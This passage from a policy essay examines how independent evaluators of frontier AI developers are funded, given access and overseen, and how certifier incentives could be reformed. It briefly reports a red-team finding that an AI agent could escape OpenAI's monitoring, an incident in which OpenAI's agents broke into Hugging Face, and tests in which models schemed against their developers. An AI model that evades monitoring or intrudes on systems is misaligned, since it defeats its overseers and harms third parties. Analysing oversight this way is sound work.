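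Accenture has the more traditional arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would place evaluators inside Anthropic, which would pay for the work directly. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic also acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out the contradiction between this position and Anthropic's direct payment.

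Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may matter little to the group as a whole, but they may matter a great deal to the managers of its new evaluation business, whose first prominent client is Anthropic.

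In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four evaluators for a new program of outside assessments. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered this closer to contract work than to outside assessment. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that its client might buy has a possible sale at stake as well as its fee.

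An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the developer for access. In the earlier example of the easy and hard tests, a client whose system passed gave the certifier further business worth 50. For METR or Transluce, the equivalent would be another invitation. Transluce expects to carry out a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, though the details are not final. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the concern is not only payment but also whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavorable report.

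### What evaluators may see and publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

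Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

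Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic announced on October 15. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest level, which adds access similar to an employee's. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

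A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded evaluators. Their terms vary, as do those at Anthropic:

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what the company's own risk staff can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information |
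| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records over four months | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment tests over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

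On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but the company's terms fall short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approved the Transluce staff who would take part, and it will decide whether to grant any further access they request.

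Each assessment also leaves out large areas. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had proposed a broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was narrower. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. But within the agreed run, METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments.

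Rules about interviewing employees may matter as much as rules about testing models. OpenAI chooses which staff members Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what these employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A developer has good reasons to check that an employee's remark is correct, but the rule also gives it a chance to keep an awkward remark out of the report.

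Some of the terms make pressure easier to detect. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so outsiders can see where evidence is missing, though they can't judge the evidence itself. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They first had two days on site, later extended to six. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work. The visits may have been short because OpenAI was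 reluctant, because the investigation was urgent, or because there are too few qualified people (METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak said publicly that they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

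Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that the reason was given only verbally and without details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni reported being told in the exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni talked too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

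OpenAI says it fired all three for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and that it didn't fire anyone for raising safety concerns. It called the conduct a "significant breach of trust". According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but didn't publicly say what else had happened. The former employees call the stated reasons a pretext.

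The public statements don't settle who is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect secrets, and they often can't discuss a dismissal in detail. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an evaluator could lose information because other employees may become more cautious about what they say. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. He is a party to the dispute, however, and no one has measured whether employees now tell evaluators less.

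The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to distance itself from METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in reply that it remained committed to outside evaluators, and METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI named in November. None of this shows that METR or any other evaluator made its evaluations less rigorous.

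### Findings against the companies that gave access

Evaluators have published criticism of the developers they depend on. In May, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

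METR published both the original review and a second version covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and told readers to rely on the original. If an evaluator publishes only the final version, the client can correct its own mistakes before anyone else learns of them.

A second set of findings, from METR, appeared on November 5, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. After about 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated this acceleration, according to KSL. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought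 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that might help other developers move faster. That could be a real safety concern, and the information is also commercially valuable.

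Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported several ways an AI agent could escape the company's monitoring. The following month, OpenAI said it had agreed in principle to another assessment of its monitoring, which it intended to be broader. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after the critical review in May. In these cases, at least, the companies invited the evaluator back after an unfavorable report.

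These are the best reasons to doubt that dependence on access always makes evaluators timid. But METR is a poor guide to how a commercial certifier would behave, because it has donors, a strong reputation and few credible rivals. Both companies were also under intense public pressure this autumn, which would have made it embarrassing to drop a critic. A small firm that depends on certification fees would have more to lose, and would attract less attention if a client replaced it.

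METR agreed in both of its reviews of Anthropic that the risk was low. The reviews therefore don't show what an evaluator would do, or what a developer would let it publish, if the evaluator thought a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

### A reward for alarming results

Evaluators may also have reasons to make AI look more dangerous. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists, social media and company founders reward dramatic findings about what a new model can do. Many evaluators are also funded by donors that back groups campaigning for AI evaluations to have a larger role in policy. Leicht worries mainly that these incentives make evaluators look self-interested, but they could also affect which tests evaluators choose.

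Developers may welcome some of these results. A finding that a model could help with a cyberattack is also an advertisement for its skill, and Leicht argues that developers promote such results by choosing which evaluators get access and what appears in system cards. METR's finding about Anthropic contradicted a public risk report, but investors may have been pleased to learn that the company was improving its models twice as fast.

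Leicht expects this attention to favor tests of what a model can do over tests of how often it misbehaves. A model can make headlines for having "schemed against its developers" whether it did so in 1 percent of runs or in 50 percent. Suppose an evaluator runs a test 300 times and reports only whether the model ever misbehaved. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once, and one that misbehaves in half of them is practically certain to, so both would get the same headline. Such a test resembles the nearly impossible one in the earlier table, which gave buyers little information because almost every system failed it.

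An evaluator eager to find a dangerous capability may test more thoroughly than a certifier hoping to clear its client. The reward for alarming findings could therefore offset some of the pressure towards weak elicitation. It would do little to improve less newsworthy work, such as checking whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators paid little attention to how developers manage risk. This finding fits Leicht's argument, but restricted access would explain it equally well.

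METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which doesn't fit a simple preference for alarming results. Donations to METR grew rapidly in a year when AI agents broke into real companies, so the growth may reflect a greater need for evaluators rather than a reward for frightening results. Leicht argues from incentives and examples. Testing that argument would require comparing the tests that evaluators chose under different funders. The same evidence is missing for certifiers paid by their clients.

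## Changing who chooses, pays and checks the certifier

In the earlier example, the certifier earned 40.40 more from the easy test than from the hard one: 30 because the easy test cost less to run, and 10.40 from future business with clients that passed. Most proposed reforms change who chooses the certifier, who pays it or who checks its work, and the same example shows how much each change could do alone. The last two rows below assume that an overseer re-examines one evaluation in five, and that a certifier caught using the easy test loses 200, which is twice its fee.

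| Arrangement | Extra profit from the easy test |
|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | 40.40 |
| A fund pays the same fee, but the client still chooses | 40.40 |
| A lottery assigns the certifier | 30.00 |
| The client chooses, and an overseer re-examines | 0.40 |
| A lottery assigns, and an overseer re-examines | −10.00 |

Moving the payment to a fund makes no difference here, because the client still decides whether the certifier gets the next fee. A lottery takes that decision away from the client, but the certifier still saves 30 by using the cheaper test. Re-examination is enough to remove the incentive to use the cheaper test if a lottery chooses the certifier, but falls just short if the client does. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the pressure that real clients can put on a certifier they pay, by haggling or paying late. Still, it suggests why the reforms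 in Gujarat, which changed selection, payment and checking all at once, may have depended on one another.

### Who chooses

To draw lessons for AI audits, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared ten American schemes for outside audits in fields such as organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. In six of them, the audited party chooses and pays private auditors, while in the other four a regulator chooses and pays public agencies to do the audits. None uses Gujarat's approach of having a regulator assign private auditors, but Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors of AI systems.

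Random assignment stops companies from shopping for a certifier, and a certifier that refuses a certificate no longer hurts its chances of working for that client again. A regulator that picks certifiers can also match them to the job, for example by sending biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But it could send a friendly certifier to a favored company and a hostile one to a company that has criticized the government. Drawing lots among the certifiers qualified for each kind of test would keep most of the benefit of matching and leave less room for favoritism.

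An assigned certifier has to learn an unfamiliar system, possibly with less help from the developer. Assignment is also easy to evade when certification is voluntary, because a developer that draws a strict certifier can withdraw and apply again later. If half the certifiers are lenient, being able to withdraw once raises a developer's chance of getting a lenient one from 50 to 75 percent. The scheme would have to make the first assignment binding, or at least publish every withdrawal.

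Developers can also offer jobs to a certifier's staff, no matter who assigned the certifier. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would make it harder for certifiers to hire, because developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

### Who pays

A pooled fund collects a levy from developers and pays the certifiers. Its main advantage is that clients can no longer bargain the fee below the cost of proper work, as the plants in Gujarat did. The levy should depend on something like a developer's size or its spending on computing, because a developer that paid per evaluation could save money by having fewer evaluations.

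The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful AI models, would charge large developers a small levy to cover the government's costs of registering them. The money would not go to certifiers, but a similar levy could pay for their work.

Whoever runs the fund has to set the fees. A fee that doesn't keep up with changes in technology can stop certifiers from investigating, as it does in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model. This could easily happen in AI evaluation as computing budgets for tests grow. The fund could reduce the risk by paying for computing separately from staff time.

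A levy also leaves developers with some influence. If a few companies supply nearly all the money, they can lobby together for a smaller fund. Tax money avoids this, but legislators can cut it, and donors to a charitable fund have their own priorities. Brundage and colleagues propose a more modest use of outside money, in which AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for published analysis of how good the audits and auditors are. This would cost much less than funding the audits, but the client would still choose and pay the certifier.

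### Who checks

Licensing and accreditation are the most common forms of supervision. All six schemes in which the audited party picks its auditor require accreditation. Accreditation does little to reduce what the certifier gains from a pass. The threat of losing a licence does more because it gives the certifier more to lose from a false pass, but only if the overseer is likely to discover one.

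An oversight board can inspect certifiers' tests. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. The auditors it could not inspect mostly audited foreign companies, and working in different countries may account for some of the difference. Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution, with power to discipline auditors. It would need staff who can judge whether a test was informative, because a certifier's records can look in order even when its tests were easy.

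Back-checks work best when they are unannounced. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. A certifier that knew which evaluation would be repeated could likewise take special care with that one. With AI, the overseer can avoid this by saving a copy of every evaluated system and choosing which evaluations to repeat only after the certifier has issued its certificates.

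Rotation reduces how much a certifier can lose by offending a client. If the client would otherwise stay indefinitely, its future fees are worth about ten times the yearly fee, at a discount rate of 10 percent. Under a three-year limit, a certifier that has just finished its first evaluation has only two more fees to lose, worth about 1.7 times the yearly fee. In the third year it has none. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit under the old system, and its auditors still reported false results on a large scale. A certifier whose term is ending may still want the client to recommend it to others.

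The evidence from accounting on rotation is mixed. American law requires accounting firms to change the partner who leads an audit, which breaks up personal relationships but lets the firm keep the client's fees. Raji and colleagues cite one study that found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes. Rotation also means losing knowledge of the client, and a new certifier might need months to understand how a developer trains, monitors and updates its models.

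Banning certifiers from selling consulting to their clients removes a second source of income that depends on the clients' goodwill. BSI already has such a rule. In research cited by Raji and colleagues, financial auditors did worse work when a client had shown interest in buying other services from them later. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold other services to those executives' companies. But another study found no such effect on independent experts' reports to the targets of takeovers. A ban costs certifiers some income, and a certifier can get around it by leaving the consulting to a sister company.

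### Two plans for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues would stop clients from choosing their auditors, or at least from paying them. Brundage and colleagues would mostly let developers keep doing both, within limits. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also say auditors should define their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the ones a company has selected.

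Standard terms would stop a developer from giving the job to whichever certifier accepts the narrowest scope or the shortest deadline, but the developer could still pick the one with the most lenient reputation. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers who know how to discount for it, but a buyer who looks only at the seal won't see the disclosure.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not make such a model a condition for going ahead.

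The plans may differ partly because Raji and colleagues draw on industries with many established auditors, while Brundage and colleagues are trying to create a profession quickly. Some contributors to the later paper also work for evaluators that such rules would govern, though not every contributor endorses every proposal. Neither plan is based on a trial with AI certifiers. The case for not letting clients choose their certifier comes from theory and other industries, as does most of the evidence for an oversight board.

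### The case for licensed, competing verifiers

The plan that has received the most attention from American legislators relies on competition between licensed certifiers. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic described a version that Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government sets the required level of safety and licenses private regulators, and each developer has to buy oversight from one of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy analyst Dean Ball compares a similar scheme, which he calls "private governance", to the supervision of banks. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation, in which the certifiers are independent verification organizations (IVOs).

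Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written into law go out of date. They say private verifiers work closer to the technology and have a reason to improve their methods because they compete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge developers' safety plans instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom (2026) argues that verifiers will stay honest because the government can revoke their licences if their work fails in practice. On this view, developers can safely choose their verifiers because the public standard and the threat of losing a licence stop verifiers from competing by being lenient.

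AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs, which could give IVOs a financial incentive against high safety standards, and recommends mandatory insurance instead. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that credit-rating agencies also had government approval, yet banks shopped among them for the top rating. An agency that refused to go along would have lost its share of a booming market, while the penalties came about a decade later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival.

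Scholl also notes that the two main versions of the plan differ in the penalties they make available. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. In Fathom's version, the verifier has no such penalties, so its main threat is to refuse certification, which would end its income from that client. Fathom has asked Congress to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early.

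### The FRONTIER Act, SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot

The July text of the FRONTIER Act applies its verification rules to developers that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's controls on catastrophic risk are adequate. The section on IVOs sets no rule for their fees. The bill sets stricter rules for a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

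The government could tighten the rules for IVOs later. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could license only organisations that had demonstrated their independence from the AI industry. A certifier that gets all its income from AI developers would struggle to show independence under a strict reading, so the effect of this requirement would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's interpretation.

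Other provisions would make lenient work harder to hide. An applicant for a licence must submit its proposed methods for approval. Once licensed, it must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer less chance to negotiate over the findings. The report must also describe any important limits on access. The government can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, so this would work as a back-check only if the government insisted on an independent assessor.

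The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on grounds including a misleading plan, serious departures from the plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if the models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception protects an honest certifier whose client ignores its advice, but it also gives every IVO a reason to list as many weaknesses and remedies as it can.

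The government would struggle to judge IVOs by whether catastrophes happen. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose careless verification raised a developer's yearly chance of such an event from 1 percent to 3 percent. With five developers, there would still be a 54 percent chance of no catastrophe in four years, so a careless IVO could easily keep a clean record. The government would have to look for bad work before it caused harm, mainly through the extra assessments.

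California and Connecticut took a different approach, in which certification brings a legal advantage.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a certifier | The largest frontier developers | Developers that want legal protection | Companies that volunteer |
| Who approves certifiers | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The state attorney general | The state's consumer protection department, which may approve up to five |
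| Who chooses and pays | The developer chooses, with no rule on IVO fees | Typically the developer | Typically the company |
| What the client gains | Compliance with the law | A shield against some lawsuits | Some help in court, but not full protection |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed, and under revision | Failed | Law, with the pilot due to start in July 2027 |

A certificate that protects against lawsuits is valuable to the client even if it reveals almost nothing about the system, so the client has more reason to look for an easy pass. Connecticut's partial protection gives clients less of that motive than California's proposal would. Connecticut's pilot could also produce useful evidence, since a policy institute will evaluate the program and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*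 reports that the pilot will last four years, and BABL AI gives the start date as July 1, 2027. Because the program will have at most five certifiers, the evaluators could learn more by collecting test plans from the beginning than by comparing pass rates at the end.

The FRONTIER Act's future is uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. If Congress doesn't pass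 the bill before the current term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

State laws on frontier models could matter more in the meantime. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois and finds that only Illinois requires third-party audits. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs) but imposes no requirements.

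### Would assignment end useful competition?

Scholl sees no good way to repair the IVO model. If developers choose their IVOs, Scholl argues, the IVOs will meet the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. If the government assigns IVOs at random, they will have no reason to compete, and the scheme relies on competition to improve the science of testing.

Theory supports the first half of the argument well, but the evidence from other industries is more mixed. Competition made New York's garages more lenient, while studies disagree about the effect of the rating agency Fitch's growth. Faster, cheaper testing can also be a real improvement. Clients would reward a certifier that automated a slow test and still found as many flaws.

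The second half of the argument, that assigned certifiers have no reason to innovate, is weaker. Under a fixed fee, an assigned certifier keeps whatever it saves by finding a cheaper method, so it still has a reason to innovate. This rewards making tests cheaper rather than better at finding flaws, but certifiers competing for clients have much the same incentive. Many recent improvements in testing have come from government institutes such as AISI, universities and nonprofits, none of which depend on selling certificates.

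Any organisation that met the standard could enter the market, and the overseer could assign more cases to certifiers that had found more planted flaws. Certifiers would then compete to be accurate rather than to please clients. This idea fits Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's result for a planner who picks the rater.

It is hard to measure certifiers' accuracy well enough to reward it. If two certifiers were each tested on ten planted flaws, with the *AuditBench* detection rates used earlier (58 and 35.5 percent), the weaker one would find at least as many as the better one 21 percent of the time. An overseer should therefore be cautious about rewarding small differences, because otherwise which certifiers get business would depend largely on luck.

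A compromise would let the developer choose from a short list that the overseer draws at random. This keeps some competition over service but also brings back much of the reward for leniency. If one of ten certifiers is lenient and clients always choose it when they can, a list of three gives it 30 percent of the work and each of the others about 8 percent. If two are lenient, they get 53 percent between them.

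Another mixed design lets the developer choose its main certifier and has the overseer assign a second one to repeat part of the work. Certifiers would still compete for clients, but each would know that another certifier might examine its choice of tests. In the example at the start of this section, this design fell just short of making the hard test more profitable, so the penalty for a bad result or the number of repeats would have to be a little higher. Each evaluation also costs more, since two organisations need access to the same system.

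### When few organisations can do the work

Any system that assigns certifiers needs several to choose from, and frontier AI may not have them. The FRONTIER Act plans for a possible shortage by giving developers a year to hire an IVO after the government licenses the first one that can take on work. Congress would also receive a yearly report on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

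Client choice is also most dangerous in a small market. If five equally large developers divided their work among three certifiers that had no other business, each certifier would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one would cost it about 60 percent of its income. Under the earlier comparison of the gains from a false pass with the risk of exposure, concern for its reputation would then keep it honest only if the discounted chance of being caught was above 60 percent, compared with 2 percent for a certifier with fifty clients.

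A cap on the share of income from any one client would help in a larger market, but it could be impossible to meet in this one. Under a limit of 15 percent, a certifier would need at least seven clients. A certifier that worked only for those five developers could not comply, so the cap would favor large companies with other business, such as Accenture, over specialists.

The threat of losing a licence is also weaker in a market with few certifiers. If the government closed one of three certifiers, the other two might be unable to take over its clients, and some developers would have no certifier through no fault of their own. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. An overseer would be more likely to use milder penalties, such as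 assigning a certifier no new cases for six months.

Licensing more firms doesn't always add independent testers. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract specialised work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the necessary skills. But if only one group in the country can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, every IVO will have to hire that group. The lottery would then change which IVO signs the report, but not who runs that test.

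An overseer could get around some of these limits by splitting the work. It could assign certifiers at random for tests that several organisations can run and give the rarest specialist tests to a public institute, much as public agencies do the work in four of the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared. The institute could also handle the back-checks, because three private firms that checked one another's work year after year would each have a reason to go easy on the other two.

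## Penalties, insurance and pay for accuracy

Re-examination lets an overseer punish a certifier for choosing an easy test, whether or not the system was flawed. Courts and regulators more often step in after a certified system turns out to have a flaw, when they can punish only the false pass. That penalty can also make the hard test more profitable than the easy one, but it has to be much larger than a penalty for choosing the easy test, because most easy tests don't end in a false pass and many false passes are never discovered.

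### How large the penalty has to be

In the two-test example, where 30 percent of systems are flawed, 27 percent of evaluations end in a false pass with the easy test and 9 percent with the hard one. The certifier earns 40.40 more by using the easy test. The hard test becomes more profitable only if the expected penalty for each false pass exceeds

$$\frac{40.40}{0.27-0.09}\approx 224$$

If someone discovers one false pass in ten, the penalty for each discovery has to exceed about 2,240, or 22 times the certifier's fee. A penalty for the choice of test can be much smaller. An overseer that re-examines one evaluation in five needs a penalty of 202 for using the easy test, but would need 1,122 if it punished only false passes and discovered one in five.

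Penalties for false passes must be far larger to deter the easy test when the flaw is rare, and rare flaws may include the most dangerous ones. If only 2 percent of systems had the flaw, the extra profit from the easy test would fall slightly, to 32.56, but the test would add only 1.2 false passes per hundred evaluations. If one in ten false passes were discovered, the penalty would have to be about 27,000, or 270 times the fee, to offset that profit.

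A certifier that uses the hard test still gives some false passes, and at an expected penalty of 224 each, these cost it 20.20 per evaluation. A court could spare it this cost by penalizing a false pass only when the certifier was negligent. The penalty could then be smaller, about 1,500 if one false pass in ten is discovered, because only certifiers that used the easy test would pay it. But the court would have to decide which tests were good enough. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice negligence is largely judged against the industry's best practices. If every certifier used easy tests, a court might find none of them negligent.

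### What limits penalties

A penalty can't take more than the certifier owns. Suppose a certifier has 50 clients a year and enough money to pay one penalty of 2,240. If it uses the easy test for all of them, the chance that at least one false pass is discovered is 75 percent, compared with 36 percent with the hard test. The higher risk costs it about 860 a year on average, but the easy test brings in an extra 2,020. The threat of a second or third penalty has no effect, because the certifier couldn't pay it. Bankruptcy would also end the certifier's future business, but a start-up with few clients has little future business to lose.

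Late discovery weakens the threat further. The Munich court expects to rule on the Brumadinho dam about eight years after the collapse. If a certifier discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a penalty eight years away is worth less than half its face value to it today, so the 2,240 would have to rise to about 4,800. By then, the people who chose the tests may work elsewhere.

Partnership on AI recommends requiring people who assess AI systems to carry professional indemnity insurance, once insurers offer suitable policies. This would provide money for victims but shift most of the penalty from the certifier to its insurer. The certifier would then have a reason to test well only if the insurer checked its work or raised its premium after a claim.

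A deposit would keep the risk with the certifier. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a similar device for AI developers, the catastrophe bond, in which a separate legal entity holds investors' money as collateral in case a defined disaster occurs. A certifier could put up its own money in the same way, but this would be expensive. If the deposit earned five percentage points less than the certifier could make elsewhere, tying up 2,240 for one evaluation would cost 112 a year, more than the fee. Using the same deposit for many evaluations would be cheaper, but it would bring back the problem that the certifier can pay only once.

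Heavy penalties can also make certifiers refuse sound systems. At an expected penalty of 224 for each false pass, the certifier in the example makes about 78 per evaluation with either test. It would make 90 by running the easy test and refusing every system. Clients who choose their own certifier would avoid a certifier that did this. But if a lottery assigns the clients and a fund pays the fee, refusing every system is the most profitable option of the three.

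The overseer would therefore have to punish needless refusals too. In the example, the certifier again does best by running the hard test and reporting honestly if the expected penalty is about 20 for each sound system refused and the penalty for false passes is raised to about 228. However, needless refusals are hard to prove, because no number of safe conversations proves that a chatbot is sound, whereas a single leak of customer data shows that it is flawed.

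Careful certifiers may also leave the market if they can't raise their fees enough to cover the penalties they will occasionally pay. Those with the most to lose could leave first, and more of the work would then go to firms that couldn't pay a large penalty anyway.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem for rules on AI providers. The regulator sees only noisy test results and wants to set rewards or penalties that keep out every provider that breaks a rule without driving out any that comply. The paper proves that this is possible only if every random mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule.

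Many ordinary checklists don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires 80 percent accuracy on each of two tasks. One model scores 95 and 70 percent, and another scores 70 and 95, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 82.5 percent on both tasks and complies, although neither model has improved. No penalties based on the test results can keep out providers that use either model alone and still admit the one that mixes them. Making the rule stricter would drive out some providers that complied with the original. An overseer that judged certifiers against a checklist could face the same trade-off.

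### Bounties and vigilant pay

An overseer can also reward good work, as the reformers in Gujarat did when they paid auditors for accurate readings. The obvious reward is a bounty for each flaw a certifier finds. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how such bounties can fail in a model of "regulatory markets", Hadfield and Clark's plan for licensed private regulators.

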